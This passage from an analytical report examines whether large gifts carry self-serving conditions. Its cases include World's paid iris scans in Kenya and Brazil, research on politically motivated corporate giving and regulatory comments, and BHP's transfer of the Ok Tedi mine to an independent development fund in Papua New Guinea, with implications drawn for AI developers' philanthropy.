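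World also controls when tokens are released. In April 2026 it announced that it would slow their release by more than 40% starting in July, to address worries about too many tokens entering the market, according to Crypto Jobs' *World Project Slows WLD Token Unlock Schedule by 40% Beginning July* (2026). Fewer new tokens should support the price, which helps investors and users who kept their tokens. People who have not yet enrolled may have to wait longer or receive less, and have no contract with World that would let them object.

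### Kenya: the court orders World to delete the scans

More than 350,000 people in Kenya enrolled with World within a week of its launch there, making up a quarter of its users at the time, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis from Strathmore University. They each received tokens worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $56, according to People Daily's *Worldcoin*. In August 2023 a Nairobi court ordered World to stop processing new biometric data until the court had heard a case against the project, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported.

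On 5 May 2025 the High Court held that the data collection had been unlawful. Justice Roselyne Aburili found that people's consent was neither free nor informed. The tokens put pressure on poor people who did not understand what they were trading, and users could not withdraw their consent without losing the tokens. Some of World's local agents had installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. World had also failed to assess the risks to people's privacy before it started collecting data, which Kenyan law requires for sensitive data, and had sent the data abroad without showing it would be safe.

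The court gave World seven days to delete the Kenyan data under the data protection commissioner's supervision. It also banned World from collecting more without a proper risk assessment or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. World therefore could not resume paying for scans just by doing a better assessment. The Katiba Institute, the Kenyan group that brought the case, later welcomed the supervised deletion.

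### Brazil: the regulator bans the payment but not the scan

By January 2025, people in São Paulo were queuing to have their eyes scanned for tokens worth about R$600, a trade that became known as "selling the eye", according to A Gazeta do Amapá. That month the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, ordered Tools for Humanity, the company that runs the scans, to stop paying for them. The company could still scan people who wanted a World ID without being paid.

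Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed. *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), a decision by one of the ANPD's directors, quotes the reasoning of his colleague Miriam Wimmer. She found that the money was often the main or only reason people agreed, and that the pressure grew with their financial need. Many also seemed not to know that they were helping to create a global digital identity. The regulator's staff worried that the harm would be irreversible, since people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password.

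World responded that the public had been misled about its work and that the scan proved someone was a unique human being, CriptoFácil reported. The company asked for 45 more days to remove the payments and paused its operations in Brazil when the ANPD refused, according to BitNotícias. It then tried to bring back the payments in two different forms.

In March 2025 the company proposed moving the payment to a separate mini-app that users would have to install themselves and that would release the tokens gradually as they used the service. Staff at the Orbs would stop discussing the money. The company also wanted to justify the scans as fraud prevention, so that it would no longer need consent. In *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, Miola (2025) rejected both proposals because people would still receive money for being scanned, and because the company had itself said that consent was the legal basis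 that protected them best. The ANPD set a fine of R$50,000 for each day that the company violated the order by paying for scans.

Two months later the company proposed a referral scheme. People would receive nothing for their own scan, but 24 hours later they could start inviting friends and earn tokens for each one who went to an Orb. The ANPD's technical staff thought this complied with the order. Its directors disagreed, because payment would still depend on somebody scanning an iris. They refused the request on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*.

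The directors were probably right, and the referral scheme might have been worse than paying people directly. Each friend would have had their iris scanned without payment unless they could recruit someone else. The scheme would also have rewarded people for pressuring their families, who might find it harder to refuse a relative than a stranger operating an Orb.

These decisions are precautionary. The ANPD still had to decide whether the consent was valid and whether World's techniques for anonymizing the data were good enough. Data protection authorities in Bavaria, France and Britain have also investigated World. Sabbat writes that they shared serious concerns but took different approaches.

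Prosecutors in São Paulo sued Tools for Humanity for R$240 million in July 2026. *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports their allegation that the company scanned more than 400,000 people in the city and paid them between R$300 and R$700 each. The claim comes to about R$600 per person, roughly what each received. InfoMoney's *MP pede R$ 240 milhões por coleta de íris* (2026) adds that prosecutors also accuse the company of concentrating on the city's outskirts. The company denies mishandling the data.

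### Does payment make consent worthless?

World's defenders can reasonably object that people do many things only for money. A cleaner who would quit if she won the lottery has still freely agreed to her job. The bans also took away an option that hundreds of thousands of people had chosen. A regulator can stop a giver from attaching a bad condition but cannot make the giver pay without one, so a Brazilian who wanted the R$600 and did not mind the scan got nothing.

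The stronger objections to World concern what people knew and whether they could change their minds. An informed adult might reasonably sell an iris scan for $100, particularly if she could later have the data deleted and keep the money. Users in Kenya could not do that. The size of the payment also hardly matters when an agent accepts the terms on someone's behalf.

Wimmer's argument about financial need still creates a problem for anyone planning to share AI wealth. If a $69 grant puts pressure on a poor person, $1,000 a month would put far more pressure on someone who had lost her wages to AI. People are less free to refuse a payment's conditions when they need the money more, but making the payment smaller would be a perverse solution because it would help them less.

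It would be better not to rely on consent for the identity check. A law could require the check, as laws do for state pensions, and forbid anyone from using the data for another purpose. A private distributor might also be able to use fraud prevention as its legal basis. Miola refused to let World switch to that basis halfway through an investigation, but did not decide whether it could have justified the scans from the start.

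### Which conditions the payment needs

Some identity check is unavoidable, because in the first year of the hypothetical pledge, when everyone on Earth gets $1.25, a fraudster with a million false identities would collect $1.25 million. Passports would not work as that check worldwide, because many of the poorest people have no official documents and a corrupt government could invent citizens.

There is also a good technical reason to scan irises instead of, say, faces. A worldwide scheme has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled, so even tiny error rates matter. Suppose a system mistakes one stranger for another once per billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, it would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers. With 8 billion enrolled, the average newcomer would match eight strangers, and hardly anyone could join. Iris patterns are distinctive enough to allow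 much lower error rates.

But few schemes need to cover the whole world from a single list. Alaska pays its residents an equal dividend under state law without scanning their eyes. A distributor can also tolerate some fraud. If 2% of claims are duplicates, the scheme wastes 2% of its money, which may be less than the cost of building thousands of Orbs and protecting the data for decades. Even a one-dollar scan would be too expensive for a payment of $1.25.

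One way to tell whose interest a condition serves is to ask whether a distributor with no other business would still want it. Such a distributor would want to check that each person enrols only once, and to keep some record of each iris, because someone whose record had disappeared could enrol again. Keeping that record conflicts with people's right to have their data deleted, and no design removes the conflict entirely. A scheme that paid once a year could delete every record after the last payment and scan people again the next year, but this would be expensive and tiresome.

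World wants to expand the use of the same credential on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, which a distributor with no other business would not need. In October 2026 it also launched an identity service for banks. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reported that Bain Capital and VanEck Funds had helped design the service, though World did not name any bank using it. World has also launched a payments app that gives better rewards to people with a verified World ID, according to The Block's *World launches 'World Money' super app with stablecoins, Stripe integration* (2026).

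People may well want these services, because proving that you are human is useful as AI gets better at imitating people. But an identity network is worth more to banks and dating apps when more people belong to it, so World would have a reason to pay for scans even if nobody there cared about basic income. Like Anthropic's free credits for Claude, the tokens bring people into the giver's own product.

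The network is still small for a project meant to include everyone. By about spring 2026 World had verified nearly 18 million people, or 0.2% of humanity, and about 39 million were using its app. In October it made its World ID app available in more than 150 countries, but people still had to visit an Orb to prove that they were human, as EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported. By then the Kenyan court's restrictions and the Brazilian ban on paying for scans had been in place for over a year.

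A distributor of AI money could leave the check for repeat claims to an outside body that sells nothing. That body would hold the iris codes and tell the distributor only whether a person had already claimed. People could then take the payment without getting a World ID or installing a wallet, and those with reliable official documents could skip the scan. World could do much the same with its own grants, but it would then be paying people who might never use its network.

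## American corporate giving: evidence that gifts follow political interest

World's condition was easy to see, since nobody could claim tokens without a scan. A company can also give to charity in the unstated hope of a political favour, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single grant whether it did. The economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi therefore looked for patterns in the grants of hundreds of large American companies, and found that a small share of the giving follows the companies' interests in Congress. In a second study, with Brad Hackinen, they found that soon after receiving a company's money, charities often write to regulators about the same rules as the company.

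### When a legislator joins the right committee

In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman from California. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The company may have wanted to please him, or the foundation may just have liked the charity.

In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues used changes in committee membership to separate these explanations. They collected the tax returns of 324 company foundations from 1998 to 2014, which list every grant above about $5,000. The average foundation gave $5.9 million a year to 125 recipients. They used lobbying reports to identify the issue each company spent most on in each two-year Congress, then worked out which House members sat on committees that handled it.

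Suppose a congresswoman from Ohio joins the Financial Services Committee. She now matters more to a bank, but not to a steel company. If the bank's foundation starts giving more to charities in her district and the steel company's does not, her new seat is a likely reason. The comparison with the steel company helps account for changes in the district, such as rising poverty, that should attract money from both. Bertrand and colleagues also compare the bank's giving in the district with its own average there, since it may always have favoured the district because it has branches there, and they allow for the bank becoming more generous everywhere.

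In this strict comparison, a 10% increase in the overlap between a company's issues and a member's committees was associated with 0.4% more charitable giving in the member's district and 6.4% more in contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives money to election campaigns. Both increases were larger when the member was a committee's chair or its most senior member from the other party.

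Corporate giving also changed when members left Congress. In a member's last term, charitable giving in the district fell by about 5% and PAC contributions by about 27%. Both recovered as the successor gained seniority. Local need probably doesn't explain the drop in charitable giving, since a congressman's retirement gives a food bank no obvious reason to need less money.

Bertrand and colleagues identified 1,087 nonprofits at which members of Congress held positions, usually on the board. An average of 5.15 corporate foundations had given to each of these, compared with 0.08 for other nonprofits. Well-known charities probably attract both politicians and donors, but a large gap remained after the economists accounted for size, location and type of work. A better test is to track the same foundation and charity over time. Each additional issue that linked the company to the charity's politician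 raised the chance of a grant that year by about 3.5% relative to a baseline of 0.43%, or one extra grant for roughly every 7,000 pairs of foundations and charities.

Some tests gave weaker evidence. Close elections increased PAC contributions but had no clear effect on charitable giving, although politicians in tight races presumably have the most to gain from gifts to their districts. The committee result also became statistically insignificant in the strictest analysis of individual charities rather than whole districts. Bertrand and colleagues argue that this analysis misses foundations that switch between charities in the same district. The result did hold for charities that got a new representative because district boundaries changed, which is reassuring because the charities themselves had not moved.

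### From a weak response to $1.13 billion

To estimate how much giving is political, Bertrand and colleagues assume that all PAC money is political and that political charity responds to committee seats just as strongly. The rest of a company's charity, by definition, does not respond at all. The response of all charity is then the political share multiplied by the response of PAC money:

0.040 = share × 0.637

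The political share of giving is therefore 6.3%. For example, if a foundation gives $1 million in a district, $63,000 of it is political. When the overlap with the member's committees rises by 10%, that $63,000 grows by 6.4%, or about $4,000, which is 0.4% of the $1 million.

American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3% of that is $1.13 billion. This is about 2.5 times that year's PAC contributions of $464 million and 35% of the $3.2 billion spent on federal lobbying. The amount is large despite the weak response because companies give far more to charity than to campaigns. The average foundation gave $21,360 per district in each Congress, while the average PAC gave $509.

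The estimate is quite uncertain. Its statistical margin of error runs from 2.7% to 10.4%, and a less strict comparison gives 15.9%. If a committee seat increases the value of a campaign contribution twice as much as the value of a charitable gift, the true share is 12.6%. If the seat increases the value of the charitable gift more, the share is below 6.3%. Only $5.5 billion of the $18 billion went through foundations. Companies gave the rest directly, and they do not have to name the recipients of direct gifts. The calculation therefore assumes that direct gifts are about as political as foundation gifts, but Bertrand and colleagues suspect that they are more political.

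The evidence does not show that the other 94% of the giving was political, but some of it may still have been self-interested. A grant meant to please a governor or impress customers would count as non-political, because it has nothing to do with House committees. The method also cannot establish whether any particular grant, including Walmart's $6,000, was political, or what the companies got for their money.

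### What charities tell regulators after a grant

American agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before making a final decision. They may discount a bank's complaint about a mortgage rule but take the same complaint more seriously from a charity for poor borrowers. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes access to housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The next year both objected to a proposed rule on mortgage lending because they thought it would stop some people from getting loans. Greenlining had good reasons of its own to object, and nobody has shown that the grant affected its view.

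In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) checked whether this happens regularly. They matched nearly a million comments that organisations sent to federal agencies between 2003 and 2016 with foundations' grants. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that received corporate money and commented at least once.

In a typical year, a given company and a given nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. A grant in the same year or the year before raised this by 76%, to about 0.31%. This compares different years for the same pair, so it accounts for pairs that often care about the same rules, such as drug companies and medical charities. The increase was 46% after also accounting for years in which either was unusually active. Grants made the year after the comment showed no such link, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding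 nonprofits afterwards.

### How to measure whether two comments are alike

Bertrand and colleagues next asked whether the comments became more similar. There were too many pairs to read, so they turned each comment into a list of numbers based on its words. A word gets more weight if it appears often in the comment and less if many other comments use it, so "the" counts for almost nothing. Their technique, latent semantic analysis, also treats words as related if they tend to appear in the same documents, so "mortgage" and "lender" count as closer than "mortgage" and "aircraft".

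An invented example with only three words shows the last step. Suppose an AI company and two charities comment on a rule about testing AI models. Each number is the weight of a word.

| Comment | "cost" | "delay" | "safety" | Similarity to the company's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| First charity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Second charity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The calculation multiplies the two weights for each word, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For the company and the first charity, this is (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0) ÷ (√5 × √2) = 0.95. Two comments with the same mix of words score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

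The real effects were much smaller than the gap in this example. After a grant, the comments of the same company and nonprofit were 6.1% of a standard deviation more similar than usual. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is also imprecise, and chance is a more plausible explanation for it than for the increase in joint commenting.

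A charity that writes "the cost is worth paying" may score close to a company that writes "the cost is too high", because their words are similar even though their opinions differ. Bertrand and colleagues therefore scored how negative each comment was and found no link between grants and agreement in tone. They take this as evidence that companies were not funding opponents who used similar words. That seems right, but the result also gives no sign that grants brought the charities' attitudes closer to the companies'.

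Agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. The text of an agency's explanation of its final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the comments of such a company than to those of other companies. The agency also cited the company by name 33% more often. These differences remained after the economists accounted for what each company spent on lobbying the agency. The citation result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters, and it was much weaker across all agencies. An agency can discuss a company's argument at length and then reject it, so neither measure shows that the companies got the rules they wanted.

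### Influence without a written condition

These patterns could arise if charities sell their opinions, or if companies look for charities that already agree with them and give those charities enough money to speak up. For example, a bank that expects a new mortgage rule might fund a housing charity that year because their interests happen to coincide on that rule. Bertrand and colleagues consider both explanations seriously, but their statistics cannot fully separate the two.

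Even under the second explanation, the grants can mislead a regulator. Suppose 100 charities have a view on a rule, 30 of them agree with the bank, and one in five can afford to comment. The regulator would normally receive 6 comments on the bank's side and 14 against. If the bank's grants allow all 30 of its allies to comment, the regulator receives 30 in favour and still 14 against. Every charity has given its honest opinion, but the majority view now looks like the minority view. The regulator could correct for this if it knew about the grants, which is a strong argument for making commenters disclose them.

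A leaked Mobil Foundation budget shows the oil company choosing grants in this way. For most of its 1994 grants, the foundation wrote a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". It recommended $15,000 for a research station in Bermuda, where one scientist's findings might influence regulation. The findings were already "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities", so Mobil did not need to ask him to change them.

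Other recipients do seem to have adjusted to their donors' interests. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly with no strings attached, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it described the evidence as "unclear". Around 2014 the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent a state commission comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of Florida Power and Light, one of its donors. The conference's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company. Similarly, the coal company Peabody stopped its grants to the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to a federal agency. The branch was told "We only give money to our friends", according to the NAACP.

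Peabody's decision was patronage by this report's definition, and it needed no contract. Once one charity has lost its grant, others can work out what is expected of them. Reporters and campaigners found these cases by looking for bad behaviour, so the cases cannot show how common it is. But *Hall of Mirrors* probably misses some of the worst examples, because it counts comments and a charity that goes quiet makes none. Save the Children dropped its campaign for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

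### Do gifts follow the news or the need?

Companies may care about the public's opinion as well as politicians'. Natural disasters are a useful test of whether companies give where need is greatest, because deaths and damage give a rough measure of it. Ballesteros and Useem (2016), in *Black Swans and the Social Value of Corporate Disaster Giving*, report that low-income countries suffered almost 85% of the deaths from major natural disasters between 1990 and 2013, but that more than 85% of companies' disaster aid went to middle- and high-income countries.

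Ballesteros and Useem defend the companies, although this looks damning. Governments and charities send most of their aid to the poorest countries, where it covers about three quarters of the cost of disasters, compared with about 1% in rich countries. Companies may therefore be filling a gap, particularly after very costly disasters such as the 2010 earthquake in Chile, when they supplied 51% of the aid from abroad. The argument is stronger for aid that rebuilds an economy than for aid that saves lives. Ballesteros and Useem also expect companies to give more where they have more business to protect.

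Shareholders seem to reward publicity. In *Disaster Relief, Inc*, Liang and Vansteenkiste (2025) examined 1,162 announcements of disaster donations by listed companies between 2006 and 2018. On average, the donor's share price fell by 0.06%, a loss of $26.2 million for an average gift of $1.5 million. Investors may have worried that managers were being too generous with shareholders' money. But the price rose when the disaster had attracted a lot of attention. Investors also responded better to gifts of goods and services than to cash, which is relevant when an AI company gives away credits for its own models.

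Liang and Vansteenkiste measured attention by deaths and damage as well as by web searches, so the disasters that brought the best returns were often those with the most victims. An earlier version, *Disaster Relief, Inc* (Liang and Vansteenkiste, 2020), found that companies were more likely to give after larger disasters, and that those that relied more on marketing were also more likely to give. The reward gives managers a reason to favor disasters that get more publicity, but it doesn't prove that they ignore need.

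Evidence from a single disaster avoids part of this problem, because the victims' needs are the same whichever company is deciding. *News Visibility and Corporate Philanthropic Response* (2015) found that after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, companies that appeared more in the news were more likely to donate and gave more. The tendency was stronger among companies with a reputation for irresponsibility. The victims could still use the money, but a less publicized disaster might not have received it.

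### Technology companies and the scientists who study them

Research funding is closer to the AI developers' situation, because scientists may have to decide whether a company's product is harmful. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, received funding from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Fewer than half of these papers disclosed the connection.

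The support went to a fairly small group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted how many years each author had received funding from or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie to a company. About a third of the papers edited by academics had editors with such ties. A young researcher who wants to criticise Meta may therefore need the approval of people who have worked with it.

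Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This would suit the companies, since the first kind of research directs attention to users and the second to the product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that funding caused the difference. The study also defines ties broadly. A paper counts if one of its authors wrote an article with a Google employee two years earlier, even if no money changed hands. On the other hand, the study relied on incomplete public records. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

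A company can influence this research without asking anyone for a favourable result. If it funds only scientists who study users, those scientists will publish more, train more students and become the field's experts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology industry also produces and controls the data that scientists need to study it. An AI developer could therefore fund its critics generously and still keep them from learning much by refusing them access to its models.

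### What this would look like in a developer's grants

None of this research covers the AI developers' own giving, but it suggests what to look for.

| If developers behave like earlier companies | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
| Grants rise in a district when its representative joins a committee that handles AI, and fall when the representative leaves | Dates, amounts and addresses of grants, with committee lists and lobbying reports |
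| Grantees comment on the same AI rules as the developer soon after a grant, in similar words | Grants listed by month, and the comments sent to agencies |
| Of two towns with equal job losses, the one in the news gets more money | Layoffs, news coverage and grants for each town |
| Researchers who study misuse by users get more support than those who study flaws in the models | All research grants, free credits and access to models, including refusals |

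The effects could be stronger for AI companies than for the average company, because AI rules attract a lot of attention and a few firms dominate the industry. Bertrand and colleagues found that grants were more closely linked to comments on rules under each of these conditions.

The invented pledge of $10 billion a year is also about 1,700 times what the average foundation in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* gave. If 6.3% of it were political, that would be $630 million a year, more than all PAC contributions in 2014. The share might fall as the total grows, though, because Congress has only 435 House districts and the political value of another youth centre must run out eventually. But recipients would have more to lose, because a large charity could replace the study's average grant of about $90,000, while few could replace $10 million.

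The OpenAI Foundation's tax returns list its grants. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may not have to publish such a list, and employees who give through donor-advised funds can stay anonymous. Even a full list might reveal little at first. If the 208 winners of OpenAI's first community grants behaved like the nonprofits in *Hall of Mirrors*, they would together comment on the same rule as OpenAI about 0.4 times a year without grants and 0.6 times with them. Detecting that difference would take thousands of grants, or a focus on the few recipients that are active in politics.

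Developers could allow a much better test by publishing their reviewers' scores, with the names of unsuccessful applicants removed from the public version. Researchers with access to the names could compare applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, since the two groups should be similar in quality and in their opinions of AI. If the winners later commented more on both sides of the debate, the money probably just gave them more time to write. If only their friendly comments increased, or their critical ones stopped, they were probably trying to please the donor.

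## Papua New Guinea: a mining company hands its shares to an independent fund

In February 2002 BHP, an Australian mining company, transferred its 52% stake in the Ok Tedi copper and gold mine in Papua New Guinea to a new body, the PNG Sustainable Development Program, which would spend the dividends on the country's people. The gift was far larger than Peabody's, and BHP gave up the power Peabody had to punish a recipient by stopping its grants. The Program has since outlasted BHP's influence and a six-year court case in which the government tried to take control of it. It now has about $2 billion, but the villagers along the river that the mine polluted have never had a vote on how the Program spends the money.

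### What BHP received for its shares

The mine opened in 1984 without a dam to hold back its waste, because an earthquake had destroyed the half-built one. *PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (Wylie, 2025) describes how up to 90 million tons of waste a year raised the bed of the Ok Tedi river, killed forest and damaged villagers' gardens. The history is sympathetic to the Program but reports many of its failures. By late 2000 BHP wanted to close the mine early because it feared the damage would hurt its finances and reputation. The prime minister, Sir Mekere Morauta, wanted to keep it open, since it was by far the government's largest source of revenue.

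They agreed that BHP would leave and the mine would carry on. *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (Coomaraswamy, 2019), a Singapore High Court judgment in the later dispute over the Program, sets out what BHP received in return. The government released BHP from liability for the mine's damage, agreed to cover claims against it and guaranteed not to prosecute it. Parliament then put these promises into law. The Program also had to indemnify BHP against environmental claims, so if villagers had sued BHP and won, their compensation might have come from a fund meant to help them.

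BHP's gift was conditional, and the condition plainly served BHP. The government granted the company its release, not the people whose land the mine had damaged, although the affected villages negotiated separate agreements on compensation and on whether the mine could continue.

Nobody knows what the courts would have made BHP pay, so it is hard to say whether the public got a fair price. The shares turned out to be worth far more than people had expected. Ok Tedi became much more profitable during the commodity boom of the 2000s, as the Devpolicy Blog (2013) noted, and by 2006 the Program had already saved as much as its founders had expected it to hold when the mine closed. BHP could not take the shares back once they became valuable, whereas Anthropic's founders can still revoke their pledges.

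### A company with no owners

The Program is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form without shareholders. Its members promise to contribute a small sum if the company is wound up, and nobody can claim its profits. The founders registered it in Singapore because of the country's strict rules on company governance, its taxes and its law, which allows this form. Morauta also wanted to keep the money away from future governments, "to protect it from sticky fingers", as he told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Yelizarova later considered a Singapore company for her trust for AI profits.

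BHP appointed three of the fund's seven directors. Papua New Guinea's central bank, its Auditor General (later its Treasurer) and its Chamber of Commerce appointed one each, and those six directors chose a seventh from Singapore. A decision needed the support of at least one director appointed by each side. BHP Billiton (2002), as the company was then called, promised that its three nominees, led by the economist Ross Garnaut, would act "entirely independently" of it.

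The Program Rules determined how the board could use the money. Two-thirds of the dividends went into a Long Term Fund to support the people of Western Province, where the mine is, after the mine closed. The other third was for current projects, and only a third of that had to go to Western Province. Ignoring running costs and debts, $90 of dividends therefore meant $60 for savings, $20 for projects across the country and $10 for projects in Western Province, where the river was polluted.

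Each year the Program had to send audited accounts and a report on its projects to BHP, the government and Ok Tedi Mining, which ran the mine. It also had to commission an independent review every three years and hold an annual meeting in Port Moresby, the capital, hundreds of kilometres from the mine.

The Program needed written consent from both BHP and the government to change these rules, and either could enforce them in court. But the founders did not give the same protection to the articles on who appointed the directors.

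### Slow spending, then too many projects

By the end of 2012 the Program had received about $1.8 billion in dividends after tax, according to Wylie. It had spent almost $475 million on 662 projects and $66 million on administration. The Long Term Fund held $1.35 billion, and another $158 million for current projects was unspent.

The Program started slowly, spending $16 million on projects in 2006 while receiving $312 million. It had only 20 staff that year, so there was a good case for waiting. The first independent review linked considerable waste to spending large sums without enough staff or procedures.

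Later the Program spent much faster, but on too many projects. At a meeting in 2009 its managers noted "a tendency to take on too much and deliver too little". By 2011 it had spent $40 million preparing to build a port at Daru and $45 million on feasibility studies for a hydroelectric scheme, but neither project had got past the preparatory stage. The hydroelectric scheme would have cost about $10 billion, more than eight times the Program's savings. The Program also launched a fish hatchery in 2005, which opened in 2010 and stalled the next year. It had more success with a small-loans bank, which opened seven branches in Western Province.

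The Program also managed its savings badly. By 2015 it had put 86% of its offshore portfolio into bonds and given nine fund managers identical instructions, and it earned 1.3% that year. Wylie estimates that it would have had $3.7 billion by 2023, about twice what it had, if it had used its later investment strategy from the start. A good strategy is easier to pick in hindsight, but someone could have spotted at the time that having nine managers do the same job was a mistake.

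Complaints about secrecy began early. In January 2003 the governor of Western Province, Bob Danaya, threatened to join landowners in shutting the mine unless Ok Tedi Mining explained more about the Program, according to the Post Courier's *Threat to shut OK Tedi down* (2003). Critics had another reason for concern because Garnaut chaired the boards of both the Program and Ok Tedi Mining. Like the directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards, he had to look after a business and the people it might harm. The Program depended on dividends from a mine that was still polluting the river. It backed a $150 million plan to reduce the damage, but also paid for studies on keeping the mine open beyond 2013.

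### The government takes the mine

Peter O'Neill became prime minister in 2011 and wanted to end BHP's role in the Program. His government told the Singapore court that many Papua New Guineans thought a foreign company should have no part in running it. In October 2012 BHP gave up its right to appoint directors. The Program failed to persuade the World Bank or the anti-corruption group Transparency International to appoint them instead, so it let the three directors on BHP's side choose their own successors. It also changed the voting rules so that a decision needed two directors from that side and only one from the Papua New Guinean side. Morauta, who had just left parliament, replaced Garnaut as chair.

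The Program now owned 63% of the mine because another shareholder had left. O'Neill said he would let the mine stay open longer only if the Program sold him those shares. Morauta offered to give them to a government-controlled trust if the Program received compensation and kept its independence. In June 2013 the Program said publicly that it was willing to negotiate its exit (Howes, 2013, *PNG Sustainable Development Program to exit Ok Tedi*).

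The talks failed, and on 19 September parliament cancelled the Program's shares and issued the same number to the government. The law let the prime minister decide whether to pay compensation, and gave the government "all necessary powers to restructure" the Program. Parliament also repealed the legal protection BHP had received in return for the shares in 2001, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PNG government takes control of Ok Tedi mine, repeals laws protecting BHP*.

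The government then froze the Program's bank accounts in Papua New Guinea and tried to replace its board. The Program closed its projects and laid off 84 of its 91 direct employees. Although the Program was in Singapore, parliament had been able to cancel its shares because they were in a Papua New Guinean company. An international arbitration tribunal ruled in 2015 that it had no jurisdiction, and the Program's lawsuits in Papua New Guinea failed too. But the Program still had about $1.3 billion, most of it abroad.

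The Program also made itself harder to capture. In October 2013 it removed the right of the three Papua New Guinean institutions to appoint directors, and five months later it gave that right to its own members. The directors had just made Morauta a member, so the board was now choosing the people who appointed it. These changes were an understandable response to the government's attempt to seize the Program, but they removed most of the influence the country's public institutions had over the board. The main exception was a seat for Western Province's most senior civil servant, who joined in 2019.

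### Why the government lost in Singapore

The government argued in court that the written contracts recorded only part of the deal. It said it had also made a partly oral agreement with BHP in October 2001 to share control of the Program equally, and that neither side could change this arrangement without the other. It added that the Program held the mine shares on a charitable trust. If the court accepted this, the changes of 2012 to 2014 would be invalid and the government could appoint three directors.

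Coomaraswamy rejected all of these claims in April 2019. A year later the Court of Appeal agreed with him. The chief justice, Menon (2020), set out the court's reasons in *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd*. The negotiators had lawyers and a neutral mediator, and had written down what they agreed at each stage. The court found it implausible that they had left something as important as control of the company unwritten. The government's own lawyer accepted that the negotiators had not meant to keep any of the deal oral. If they had left something out by mistake, the government should have asked the court to correct the documents, but it had not.

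Singapore courts can add a missing term to a contract only when the parties never thought about the issue. Charles Mercey, the banker who had mediated the talks, testified that everyone knew they could lock in the rules for appointing directors. "But they chose not to," he said, because they cared more about locking in the Program Rules. The charitable trust claim depended on the oral agreement, so it failed as well.

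The government's best argument was that if the directors could rewrite the company's constitution, they could presumably delete its purpose and spend the money on something else. Menon acknowledged that the government's case had "some intuitive attraction", but pointed out that the Program Rules require the directors to follow the company's stated purposes. He concluded that the restriction on changing the rules also protects the purposes.

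At the trial, the Program had seemed to say that its directors could change the purposes. The government lost the case but gained a ruling that the directors cannot redirect the money without the government's consent. The Program said that both sides could have spent their legal fees much better on development, according to *Court dismisses Govt's appeal* in The National, a Papua New Guinean newspaper.

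### The case for government control

The judges had to decide what the parties had agreed in 2001, not who ought to control the money. The government said it was the people's legitimate guardian because they had elected it. This is a serious argument, because the Program was planning ports, power stations and roads that would shape a poor region for decades, and voters could not remove its directors for bad decisions as they could a government. The directors had also changed the rules on their own appointment three times in less than 18 months.

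The government's record weakens the argument. It ran a fund to smooth out its mining revenue, but effectively mortgaged it in the early 1990s and had used it up by the middle of the decade. Wylie also reports an official taskforce's finding that almost half of a $2.75 billion government development fund was lost to corruption and mismanagement. This was part of the Program's case against the government, which is a reason for some caution. But the 2013 law gave little reassurance, because it left compensation for a 63% stake in the country's largest mine to the prime minister's discretion.

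The national government also represented the people downstream poorly. When BHP wanted to close the mine, the government owned a fifth of it, relied on its revenue and fought to keep it open despite the pollution. Taboi Yoto, a later governor of Western Province, had a better claim to speak for them. He said that the province owned the Program and that all the Program's money should go through the government system. However, according to a 2009 note to the Program's Advisory Council that Wylie quotes, successive provincial governments tended to misuse their revenue, and many schools and health posts had closed.

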